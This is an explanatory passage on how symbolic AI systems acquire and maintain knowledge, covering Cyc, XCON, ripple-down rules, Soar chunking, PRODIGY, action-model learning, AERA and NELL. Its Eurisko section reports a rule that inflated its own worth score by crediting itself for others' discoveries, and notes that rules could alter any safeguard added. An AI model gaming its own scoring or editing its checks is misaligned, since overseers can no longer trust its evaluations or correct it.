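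Either way, the engine first has to find the contradictions. This is feasible for a robot with a few dozen beliefs, but not for a large knowledge base written in an expressive logic, because no program can always determine whether a set of statements in first-order logic is consistent. Cyc, the best-known attempt to write general knowledge into a machine by hand, had to do without overall consistency.

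### Cyc's language and contexts

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research organisation in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp later took it over. The project aimed to write down common knowledge that people usually leave unstated. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with the sentence "President Abraham Lincoln was assassinated". A reader who understands it also knows that Lincoln was not President two months later, that his assassin was on the same continent, and that nobody can assassinate a chair.

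Cyc's first notation listed the properties of each thing, such as "mercury is an unalloyed metal". It could not express "all mammals have legs" or "Joe believes Tom's birthday is tomorrow". The project moved to CycL, an extended form of first-order predicate logic, which has "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists". CycL also allows statements about statements, so the knowledge base can record who entered a rule and when.

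Most general statements have exceptions, such as three-legged dogs to the rule that dogs have four legs. Every assertion in Cyc therefore has one of five truth values: monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false or monotonically false. "Monotonically" means that the statement has no exceptions, while new knowledge can override a default. When there are arguments for and against a statement, the engine weighs them. As a rule of thumb, it gives a rule without exceptions more weight than a default, other things being equal. Each argument consists of facts, rules and inference steps, much like the chains of arrows in the robot's graph. Panton and colleagues show part of an argument that the Earth cannot run a marathon because inanimate objects can't.

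Cyc's builders handled contradictions by dividing the knowledge base into microtheories, each an explicit context with its own assumptions. A father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire, and then that vampires don't exist, is speaking first about fiction and then about the real world. Assertions within a microtheory must agree with one another but may contradict assertions in other microtheories. Microtheories also save repetition. The one for normal physical conditions can contain "fluorine is a gas" without restating the temperature and pressure, because its assumptions about them apply to everything in it. Searches also run faster when the engine can ignore irrelevant contexts.

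The delivery robot could use a weekday microtheory in which the corridor is open and a weekend one in which it is locked. The engine would then no longer treat a contradiction between the two as an error. If a clerk files a Saturday closure under weekdays, the engine may find no contradiction to flag. The robot also needs a way to tell which context it is in, because if it picks the wrong one, its beliefs will be consistent but wrong.

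### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had by then taken a person-century of effort. It had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms, and its engine had inferred and stored millions more. Most of that effort went into codifying knowledge about the concepts.

A computer can apply thousands of rules in a moment, but people supply them slowly, a problem researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The experts who have the knowledge are short of time and often can't express it as rules, so knowledge engineers, who can write the notation, have to interview them.

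Cycorp tried to widen the bottleneck with tools that let people enter knowledge without learning CycL, and it measured how fast they worked. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, give these rates:

| Task | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Fill in English-language forms about terrorist attacks | 96 facts |
| Accept or reject suggested facts, such as what a café sells | 609 reviewed, 414 accepted |
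| Judge sentences that Cyc had generated as guesses, skipping any the reviewer could not judge | About 240 |
| The same, on an unfamiliar subject, looking up the answer when necessary | About 60 |
| Write rules, as an expert | About 3 |
| Review rules that a learning program had generated | 20 reviewed, 1 or 2 correct as they stood |

People entered facts about thirty times faster than rules, yet rules provide much of Cyc's ability to answer new questions. Witbrock and colleagues attribute the difficulty of entering rules to a mismatch between what formal reasoning requires and how people think about their own reasoning. Their volunteers had trouble even with "croissants contain flour", because they confused croissants in general with a particular croissant. Choosing from a list was easier for participants than composing entries, and they enjoyed it more.

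Generating the rules automatically helped less than the last row may suggest. From facts about ten predicates, the learning program FOIL produced about 300 rules. A reviewer found 7.5% of them correct and another 35% in need of only minor editing. Reviewing therefore yielded about one and a half correct rules an hour, plus seven that needed minor editing, compared with three an hour written from scratch. The gain depends on how long the editing takes, which Witbrock and colleagues do not report.

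Quicker entry also let in more mistakes. Cyc automatically rejects an entry that directly contradicts its existing knowledge. For example, it would reject the claim that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture, because nothing can be both an animal and a manufactured product. But it accepts a false date for a real event, because the date contradicts nothing in its knowledge base. The terrorism forms yielded tens of thousands of useful assertions, but also many incorrect ones. Witbrock and colleagues suggest accepting an answer only when several volunteers agree on it.

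### Lenat's case for building by hand first

Lenat began in machine learning. His 1976 program AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb, rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting things to find. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) offered the explanation that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, for instance by analogy, so a program with little knowledge learns slowly. He estimated that even the largest learning programs held about ten thousand things, compared with a billion for a six-year-old child. One remedy would be to build a robot with a child's instincts and let it grow up. The other, which he called priming the pump, was to write down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows. The program could then learn by reading and asking questions.

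Panton and colleagues give two reasons against having a program learn by reading from the start. Books rarely state the most basic facts, such as that people who die stay dead. Reading also takes common sense, because grammar alone doesn't always show what a pronoun refers to. In "the police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the protestors.

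Lenat's argument was specific enough to test. In 1989 he had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He thought that from about then on, it would be more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself. He half-jokingly gave 1 September 1994 as the date on which machines would learn. He also reported, as an encouraging sign, that each new fact was taking less work as the basic vocabulary settled.

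The most detailed account of what happened next is *Cyc* (2025), an archival history of the project by Yuxi Liu. It estimates the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity. The available counts are not strictly comparable, since "entries", "axioms" and "assertions" may cover different things, but the trend is clear:

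| Date | Size of the knowledge base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 500,000 entries | Lenat |
| End of 1994, as forecast | About 50 million entries | Lenat |
| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written axioms | Lenat |
| Mid-2004 | 2.2 million facts and rules | Witbrock and colleagues |
| 2025 | About 30 million rules | Liu |

By these figures, Cyc gained about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 rules per person-year over the whole project. The measure is crude because much of the later labour went into software and work for customers. But if Cyc had begun to learn mostly by itself, the rate should have risen many times over.

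Liu's history also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on ordinary expert-system and database methods, that its publications mostly describe how to put knowledge in and seldom what came out, and that it never performed on public benchmarks. Cycorp's secrecy makes this verdict hard to test, since Cyc might be better than outsiders can tell. But a company that needed customers had a strong reason to publish a convincing test. Gary Marcus, who worked with Lenat on an unfinished paper about the project's lessons, is a more sympathetic critic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. He describes Cyc as awesome in scope but unwieldy in implementation, and he regards its proprietary status as its biggest problem for academics.

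The bottleneck remained when Cyc was put to commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider trading in which Cyc flagged two people because an old organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. Cyc had made the common-sense inference that people who sit together know each other. Yet for each new client, staff still interviewed experts and went through documents before loading what they had learned into Cyc.

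Lenat was wrong that machines needed a large hand-built knowledge base before they could learn from text. Language models have since acquired a great deal of common knowledge from text without anyone first writing it down for them in logic. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that programs now do well on the Winograd schema challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles like the one about the police, without the explicit common sense that it was meant to measure. A program that turns text into logical statements still needs reliable knowledge to check them against, as Cyc did with the lawn furniture, but it is unclear how large that body of knowledge has to be.

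### A successor to Cyc

The proposal by Chaudhri and colleagues came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. Witbrock, who led the work on Cyc's entry tools, co-wrote it. Chaudhri and colleagues accept that language models contain enormous amounts of knowledge, but point out that it is mostly implicit and that nobody can formally guarantee how a model will use it. They want a body of knowledge that people can examine and verify, for uses such as tax calculations, robot planning and fact-checking.

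Their plan differs from Cyc most in who controls the resource. Cyc belonged to one company, and its free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the whole. A non-profit foundation with academic and commercial members would run the new resource under a permissive open-source licence. Instead of adding to a single store, contributors would publish separate modules on a shared site modelled on Hugging Face, the repository for machine-learning models. An engineer could install a module as easily as a Python library.

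The modules would serve particular tasks and could use different notations. Each formal statement would include its source, such as a text or image, and the context in which it holds. Public test sets would check the reasoning steps as well as the answers. Language models would draft formal statements and help experts put their knowledge into words, and people would review the results.

This proposal would end the secrecy and reduce the cost, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of combining modules by different authors. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to translate knowledge from one notation to another, and two modules in the same notation can still use the same word with different meanings. They also report a shortage of successors for the people who teach knowledge representation, so expert reviewers may be scarce. The proposal contains no estimate of how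 much reviewing would be needed.

### Maintaining XCON

General knowledge changes slowly, but a company's product range changes constantly, and XCON's history shows how that affects a large set of rules. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. XCON corrected the order and determined where each component went in the cabinets. DEC had tried several times to automate the job before John McDermott and associates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the system, originally called R1.

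According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and its savings were estimated at $25 million a year.

The knowledge base of R1, which DEC called XCON, was never finished, according to Polit's account from inside DEC, *R1 And Beyond*. Carnegie Mellon delivered about 750 rules in 1980, and the system needed correction and extension before DEC could depend on it. The maintainers were mostly engineers without AI expertise, and none of them knew the language of the rules. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over. By then there were about 1,000 rules, and a few years later there were 2,500. When DEC acquired a related system for its sales staff, the XCON maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people, eventually through a fourteen-week course and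 a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system.

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*). That is about 60 changed rules a week. At the three rules an hour that Cycorp's experts managed, writing them would take one person about six months a year, which a large company can easily afford. Most of the work was therefore probably finding the right rules to change and working out what else each change would affect. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

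### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules are a different response, designed so that a new rule can't disturb the old ones. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces the method to the problem of maintaining medium to large rule bases. Developers on traditional projects had given maintenance little thought because they expected a long initial analysis to produce a complete model. Ripple-down rules let the expert correct the model one case at a time, on the assumption that it will be incomplete.

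Pathology laboratories were an early setting for the method. In the early 1990s a hospital in Sydney used it to add comments to test reports, and the pathologists wrote the rules themselves. A simplified example uses TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroid gland produces too little of its own hormone:

```
Rule 1       if TSH is high
             comment: "thyroid may be underactive"

  Rule 2       except if the patient takes thyroxine
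               comment: "dose may be too low"

    Rule 3       except if treatment began under six weeks ago
                 comment: "too early to judge the dose"
```

When only Rule 1 exists, a report arrives for a patient who already takes thyroxine, a replacement hormone, and the pathologist rejects the rule's comment. The system retrieves the case that prompted Rule 1 and lists how the two patients differ. The pathologist picks the difference that matters and types the right comment, and the system attaches these to Rule 1 as an exception, Rule 2. The engine checks Rule 2 only after Rule 1 has matched, so the correction cannot affect any other part of the tree. It also can't change the comment for the original patient, because she did not take thyroxine.

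The expert therefore only has to justify choosing one conclusion over another, without understanding the whole rule base or explaining her knowledge in general terms. This suits people who find it easier to correct a mistake than to state a principle.

The method has its own drawbacks. If an exception applies under five different rules, someone has to discover and enter it five times. The stored cases protect only patients who resemble them. Corrections also depend on a reader noticing the error, so a plausible but wrong comment can go uncorrected for years. The method would also have suited XCON's problem poorly, because when a manufacturer withdraws a component, rules that were right become wrong, and a tree that grows only by exceptions would add new rules without removing the old ones.

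### How hand-written knowledge fails

Missing facts are the most common failure and the hardest to detect from the knowledge base alone. In most agent languages, a missing fact has the same effect as a negative answer, as with the robot's corridor. Cyc has a truth value for "unknown", and its builders can also declare a list complete, as they have for countries. If someone enters an event in a country that isn't on the list, the entry probably contains a mistake, whereas an unfamiliar personal name is probably just a new person. But someone has to make each declaration, and it can be wrong.

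A system may still produce an answer in cases its designers did not anticipate. Panton and colleagues repeat two examples that Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha used to criticize expert systems. One program approved a car loan for an eighteen-year-old applicant who had reported twenty years in the same job. Another, designed to diagnose skin diseases, received answers about a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots and diagnosed measles. The rules worked as written, but neither program had the knowledge needed to detect that its input was absurd. People don't think to write down facts as obvious as "cars do not get measles" until a program needs them.

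Rules that are correct separately can also go wrong together. Suppose one rule sends fragile parcels by the lift, another tells the robot to wait while the caretaker is using the lift, and a third returns any parcel to the dock after ten minutes of waiting. If the caretaker uses the lift all morning, a fragile parcel will go back and forth between the lift and the dock. XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs. Nearly all of these were surely harmless, but there were too many for anyone to confirm that by reading them, and checking pairs would miss a problem like this one, which involves three rules. Separate contexts and ripple-down exceptions both help by limiting where a rule applies.

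Truth maintenance does not detect stale facts. If the recipient of parcel 7 moves to another office, `office(recipient7, room12)` remains a premise, and every conclusion drawn from it keeps its support until someone withdraws the premise. Recording a date and a source with each fact would at least show which facts are due for a check. Cyc's builders kept the data that changes fastest out of the knowledge base. Stock prices, for example, stay in an outside database, and Cyc holds only a description of what each column means, which it uses to look up the current price when a question needs it. That description is itself a hand-written fact, so it can also go stale. If the database's owner changes a column from dollars to euros and nobody updates the description, Cyc will retrieve current prices but draw wrong conclusions about their value.

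## Learning rules from the agent's own experience

People spent a great deal of labour writing and maintaining the rules in Cyc and XCON. An agent that derives rules from the problems it solves avoids some of that labour. When it solves a problem, it can record the facts and steps that led to the result, then keep the useful part of that record as a rule.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar's method is called chunking, and Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, present it as a general learning mechanism. It starts from an impasse, such as the delivery robot's tie between the corridor and the lift. In the substate, the robot's rules estimate how long each route will take:

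```
open(corridor)                        -->  time(corridor, 2)
queue(lift)                           -->  time(lift, 6)
battery(80)                           -->  enough_power
time(corridor, 2) & time(lift, 6)     -->  better(corridor, lift)
```

The last line resolves the tie, and Soar traces it backwards. The comparison used two travel times, which came from the open corridor and the queue at the lift. Both facts were in the original state before the impasse, so the tracing stops there and they become the conditions of a new rule, or chunk:

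```
if     corridor and lift are both proposed
       open(corridor) & queue(lift)
then   the corridor is better than the lift
```

The battery check ran in the same substate, but the result didn't depend on it, so the rule leaves it out. If one of the steps had tested the weight of parcel 7, Soar would have replaced the parcel's name with a variable, and the rule would apply to any parcel of that weight. The next time the robot faces an open corridor and a queue, the learned rule fires during elaboration and no tie arises.

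*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes chunking as a form of caching, since it stores a result that the agent once had to work out. It also notes that chunking only creates rules, and never deletes, modifies or replaces them. Old errors therefore persist. Suppose the lift estimate should have been one minute. A programmer can correct the rule that produced it, but the chunk no longer includes the estimate, so the agent will go on preferring the corridor. A truth maintenance system would have withdrawn the preference along with the estimate.

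The chunk makes Soar faster but adds no new knowledge if every step in the substate was a sound inference. But if any step was a guess, Soar stores the guess in the same form as everything else.

### From one instruction to a general rule

Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes Instructo-Soar, an agent built on Soar that uses both kinds of step. A person teaches it in English while it works in a simulated room with a robot, tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It begins with simple actions such as moving to a table or closing its hand, and asks for help whenever it reaches an impasse.

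When the instructor types "Pick up the red block", the agent has no operator for this, so it creates one and asks what to do. The instructor answers with a series of steps, beginning with "Move to the yellow table" and ending with "The operator is finished". The agent doesn't yet know what picking up is supposed to achieve, so it cannot explain why any of the steps helps and memorises them exactly as given. It can then repeat the task with the red block from the same starting position, but it cannot yet pick up anything else.

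The last instruction lets the agent guess the goal. The agent assumes that everything that has changed since the request is part of the goal: the robot is at a table, it holds the block, and the block and gripper are in the air. It shows this list to the instructor, who can delete the condition about the table.

Now the agent has both a goal and a sequence of steps. It recalls each step, simulates it and what follows, and checks whether the simulation reaches the goal. If it does, chunking traces back the conditions that mattered. "Move to the yellow table" becomes a rule along these lines:

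```
if     the goal is to pick up an object
       the object is small and is on a table
       the gripper is open
then   propose moving to that table
```

The rule drops the colour because no step in the simulation depended on it. It adds a size condition because the gripper can only hold small things, although the instructor never mentioned size. With similar rules for the other steps, the agent can pick up a green block, or resume halfway through if another robot takes the block away.

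Generalising takes time, and Huffman and Laird compared two ways of scheduling it. When the agent explained all the steps for "pick up" straight after the first attempt, it paused for 304 decision cycles, about 11 seconds on their computer. When it explained one step at a time during later attempts, its longest pause was 75 cycles. The agent can explain a step only when it already knows how to get from there to the goal, so the second method starts with the last step and needs one attempt per step. A nine-step procedure took nine attempts to generalise, or six when the instructor divided it into smaller named tasks.

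### Where the explanation goes wrong

The quality of the general rule depends on the accuracy of the simulation used to learn it. Huffman and Laird removed the agent's knowledge of secondary effects, including the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The block then stayed on the table in the simulation, so the explanation failed. The agent fell back on rough heuristics, such as including any short chain of relations that links the objects in the step to the objects in the goal. The resulting rule was too narrow because it covered only blocks, but also too broad because it covered blocks of any size.

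Missing knowledge at least produces a visible failure. Small errors can also add up over a long simulation, and occasionally the agent appears to reach the goal when the real actions would not, so it confidently learns a rule from a false explanation.

The agent can guess wrong even about a single action. When told "To turn on the light, push the red button", it infers that pushing the button turns on the light, and proposes as conditions that the light is off and that the light and the button are on the same table. It misses the condition that matters, the button's colour (a green button in the same room only dims the light), so the instructor has to add it.

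An agent learns a better rule when its instructor gives a reason. If the agent asks why it must never grasp green blocks and the instructor says "Trust me", it learns only to avoid holding green blocks. If the instructor says that green blocks are explosive, the agent connects this with what it knows about explosions. When it is later told that blue blocks are explosive too, it avoids them without being told to.

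Instructo-Soar asks the instructor to confirm nearly everything it induces because it cannot recover from incorrect knowledge. For example, the instructor cannot say "never grasp red blocks" and later allow the ones with safety signs. Huffman and Laird mention a successor that corrects overgeneral rules when an action doesn't have the expected result. Confirmation covers only a small part of what Instructo-Soar stores; a test scenario of 100 instructions produced about 4,700 chunks. The robot worked in a room where it saw everything perfectly and no action failed by chance.

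A language model can also write Soar rules directly, as in the system by Yuan and colleagues, but those rules don't come from the agent's own experience.

### When learning makes an agent slower

Every stored rule has a running cost, because the engine must keep checking whether it applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the condition that follows: over time, the benefits of a learned rule must outweigh the cost of testing it. Steven Minton turned this into a measure for PRODIGY, a planning program that learns which choices to prefer or reject:

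utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

Suppose a rule applies to one decision in twenty, saves 400 milliseconds of search each time it applies, and takes 12 milliseconds to test at every decision. Its utility, the average time it saves per decision, is 400 × 0.05 − 12, or 8 milliseconds. If the robot moves to a busier building, where the test has to check more parcels and takes 30 milliseconds, the utility falls to −10. The rule is still correct, but the agent would be faster without it. Researchers call this the utility problem.

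PRODIGY explains why a choice succeeded, failed or interfered with another goal, and generalises the explanation into a rule. It then simplifies the rule to make it faster to test, and monitors it while solving further problems. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book in *Book Review*, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a workshop. It was almost as fast as with hand-written control rules. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices and conflicts between goals.

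These results are good, with some reservations. PRODIGY was sensitive to the order and choice of its training problems, so Minton gave it easy ones first. Zito-Wolf points out that good control rules should bring larger gains as problems get harder, because they cut down an exponentially growing search, but that the published data do not clearly show this. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) found that the method depends on nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning within themselves. In some cases a program called STATIC could match PRODIGY by analysing the problem definition, which suggests that experience contributed little there. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) kept PRODIGY's planner but replaced its rough estimates of utility with a statistical test on randomly drawn problems.

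### Expensive chunks

In Soar the problem took an extreme form, in which a handful of new rules could slow the whole agent. Tambe and colleagues measured eight tasks before and after chunking. They separated the number of rule actions the agent carried out, which learning should reduce, from the time spent on matching:

| Task | Reduction in actions | Overall speed after learning (1 = unchanged) |
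|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 10.3 |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 0.25 |

The agent needed far fewer actions in every task. But in the magic square, where it places numbered tiles so that the lines have equal sums, each action took about 25 times as long after the agent had learned five chunks, and the whole task took four times as long.

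The grid task, finding a path between two points, shows the cause. A chunk learned from a three-step path has conditions of the form "A connects to B, B connects to C, C connects to D", and the engine matches it by looking for every combination of points that fits. If each point has four neighbours, there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths to try from a single starting point, and each further step multiplies that number by four. The original search may have been much shorter because other rules guided the agent, which could then find a path in time proportional to its length. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) explain that chunking left out those control rules to make its chunks more general, so the learned rule searched all paths of the same length.

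Tambe and colleagues proposed a simpler rule notation that guarantees a limit on the computation needed to match any chunk. But programmers need more rules to describe a task, and the agent may learn narrower ones. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) kept the full notation and made each learned rule preserve the structure of the reasoning it came from, including the control rules. On the grid task, the average time was 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with ordinary learned rules and 0.34 seconds with structured ones. On the magic square, the first ordinary learned rule produced over eight million partial matches and exhausted the computer's memory. Structured rules cut the average time from 4.51 seconds to 0.50.

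Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had built in Soar. A large number of rules need not be a problem either, since Kim and Rosenbloom cite work in which a system learned more than a million rules and could still use them efficiently. Matching time depends much more on how many combinations of facts the engine must consider for each rule than on the number of rules.

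### Learning what actions do

Both Instructo-Soar and PRODIGY need an action model before they can explain anything. An action model lists each action's preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts the action changes. An agent can learn an action model from recorded runs that show the state before and after each action.

Suppose the delivery robot has two recordings of a successful `pick_up` at the dock:

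| Fact | Run 1, before | Run 1, after | Run 2, before | Run 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at dock | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Parcel at dock | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gripper empty | yes | no | yes | no |
| Corridor open | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lights on | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An open corridor cannot be a precondition, because the action worked in run 2 when the corridor was closed. The parcel is no longer on the dock and the gripper is no longer empty, so the action's effects include both changes. The lights were on both times, so they may be necessary or irrelevant.

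Safe action-model learning, which Roni Stern and Brendan Juba introduced in 2017, keeps as a precondition every fact that was true (or false) before every recorded use of the action. The robot therefore will not pick up parcels in the dark until it has a recording of someone doing so. The recordings also don't show whether `pick_up` itself switches the lights on, but the robot will only use the action when they are already on, so its prediction that they will be on afterwards is right either way.

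Stern and Juba proved that any plan made with such a model will run without failing and reach its goal in the real environment. They did not prove that the robot will find a plan whenever one exists, and with few recordings it may find none. If it has enough recordings of problems drawn from the same source as the new ones it will face, it will probably be able to solve most of the new ones.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Actions must always have the same effects in the same state, the recordings must show every relevant fact correctly, the preconditions must be a plain list of facts with no either/or conditions, and the environment must stay the same afterwards. If the gripper needs a charged battery but the vocabulary has no word for the battery, the robot can make a supposedly safe plan that fails. A person usually chose that vocabulary, so the guarantee still depends on human judgement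 about what could matter.

### World models as programs

A list of preconditions and effects cannot easily describe a bouncing ball or an enemy that moves at random. Recent systems write the model of the environment as a short program that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A language model proposes the code, and the system keeps or revises it depending on how well the code reproduces recorded experience.

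This approach assumes much more than safe learning does. Given the two recordings at the dock, a language model would probably leave the lights out of its program, because its training text includes a great deal about picking things up. That would usually be right, and the robot would need fewer recordings. But if this particular gripper relied on a camera, the program would fit every recording and still fail in the dark.

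In *One Life to Learn* (2025), Khan and colleagues tested how little experience an agent needs to learn a model of its environment. Their system, OneLife, explores a version of Crafter, a survival game with random events, for a single episode without human guidance or a stated goal. It builds its model from many small laws, each with a precondition and an effect, and learns how much to rely on each one. The researchers tested the model on distinguishing plausible next states from implausible ones and on predicting what would happen. OneLife did better than a strong rival method in 16 of 23 scenarios. PoE-World, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), also combines many small programs. From brief demonstrations, it learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge that a planner could use, including on levels that weren't in the demonstrations.

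Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a language model a game's written rules and some recorded play, and had it write a program for the game. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The researchers tested this system on ten games, five of which involved hidden information. They had invented four of the ten so that the language model could not have seen them before. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine games. Because the written rules supplied much of the information needed to write the program, the result is better evidence for planning with an explicit program than for learning one from experience.

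All three tests took place in games, where software can report the exact state. A robot would first have to turn camera images into facts, and any mistake in that step would end up in the recordings.

### AERA's interview

In these systems, people choose when the agent learns and what it does with the result. AERA, designed by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, keeps learning and revising its models as it runs. Its designers write a small "seed" containing the top-level goals, a few starting models and a basic vocabulary.

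Each model links one pattern to another, for instance "if I ask someone to pick up an object, that person will pick it up". The engine runs a model forwards to predict what will happen and backwards to find subgoals. If the goal is for a bottle to be in someone's hand, the same model makes asking that person to pick it up a subgoal. When something happens that no model predicted, AERA builds candidate models from the events just before it. It tracks how often each model predicts correctly and stops using those that predict poorly.

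In the best-known experiment, an AERA agent called S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling things like aluminium cans, glass bottles and wood. The conversation was unscripted and used a vocabulary of about 100 words. S1 received the general goals of an interviewer and an interviewee but no grammar. After about 20 hours of observation, it could take either role. It had learned how to form and understand sentences, when to speak, and how to point at an object while saying "this".

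S1 learned a wide range of skills from watching two people, but only for conducting an interview, and its designers had already specified what each participant was trying to achieve. They also chose the topic and the setting, so the experiment cannot show how well the method would work with a larger vocabulary or with goals that are poorly described in the seed.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

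PRODIGY and AERA both keep the rules that score well. Eurisko, which Lenat built after AM, shows what can happen when rules can affect their scores. Eurisko applied its rules of thumb to the rules themselves to produce new ones. Each rule had a worth score of up to about 1,000. When a discovery proved valuable, Eurisko raised the scores of the rules listed as its discoverers, and it used high-scoring rules more often.

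In his 1983 account of Eurisko, Lenat describes one of the first rules the program created, which quickly reached a worth of 999. He and his colleagues couldn't see at first why it was valuable. Monitoring showed that after other rules made a valuable conjecture, it added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Nobody had designed the rule to do this. Eurisko produced many variations and favoured the ones with high scores, so a variation that raised its own score was bound to do well, even without any understanding of the scoring system. Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually stopped the rules from modifying a small part of the program.

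That protects the record of who discovered what, but a rule can also distort a score without writing to it. In PRODIGY, several rules may contribute to the same saving. Zito-Wolf notes that ineffective rules can dilute the savings credited to good ones, so the monitor rates them wrongly.

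## Extracting facts from text

An agent that learns only from its own experience has no knowledge of things it hasn't encountered. Much of the knowledge the delivery robot needs is already in staff newsletters, directories and building guides, and a program that could extract it would save people a lot of typing. Such programs usually produce triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

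Suppose the newsletter prints this sentence: "Jordan, who runs payroll, has moved from room 9 to room 12." The robot's store still contains `office(jordan_lee, room9)`. Extraction takes five steps, and each can go wrong:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate statement | "Jordan", "has moved to", "room 12" | The program takes the first room after "moved" and gets room 9. |
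| Map the words to entities and relations | `office(jordan_lee, room12)` | The program picks Jordan Price, who works in sales. |
| Score the candidate | 0.9, because the newsletter is usually right | The intranet has copied the newsletter, so the program counts two independent reports and gives 0.99. |
| Check it against the store | It conflicts with room 9, and the newer report should win | The program trusts the older fact because it was there first. |
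| Accept or reject it | Replace the old fact and record the source and date | The program demands a score of 0.95 and rejects a true fact. |

Later steps often miss earlier errors. If the first step produces room 9, the candidate matches the store, so the program discards it as already known and Jordan's parcels keep going to the old office. If the second step picks Jordan Price and the store lists no office for him, the program finds no conflict.

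### NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), built at Carnegie Mellon University, began extracting facts from the web around the clock in January 2010. According to *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), people started it off with an ontology, a vocabulary of categories and relations, with hundreds of entries such as `Sport` and `AthletePlaysSport`. They also supplied about a dozen examples for each entry, which for `Sport` might include "baseball" and "soccer". NELL also had 500 million web pages, later 1.2 billion, and could run 100,000 Google searches a day.

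To get from a dozen examples to thousands, NELL trained several learners for each category, each using different evidence. To decide whether "Pittsburgh" is a city, one learner used the spelling, since many names ending in "burgh" belong to cities. Another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of", and a third checked whether web pages listed the name alongside known cities. Others used live searches, images and numerical representations of words. For relations, NELL learned phrases that connect two names. One example Mitchell (2010) showed in a talk is "X is the Tiger Woods of Y", which apparently links a player to a sport.

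The team coupled these learners through constraints, so that each limited the mistakes of the others. Learners that judge the same phrase should agree. A beverage must also be a food and cannot be a city or an emotion, and the relation `zooInCity` must link a zoo to a city. NELL also searched its stored beliefs for regularities and turned them into rules, which suggested new beliefs and served as further constraints. By 2018 it had over 4,100 learning tasks and more than a million constraints. A candidate belief that violated a constraint lost some of its score, but NELL could still accept it.

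In each iteration, the learners proposed additions and deletions, and a component called the knowledge integrator assigned each belief a confidence level. Every learner then retrained on the updated store.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that NELL had 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, an estimated 74% of them correct. *Never-Ending Learning* (2015) gives over 80 million beliefs, and the 2018 paper of the same title gives about 120 million. These larger totals consist mostly of low-confidence candidates. In July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million, or 3%, with high confidence, meaning that one learner had scored the belief at least 0.9 or several had proposed it independently.

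### NELL's accuracy and the corrections it received

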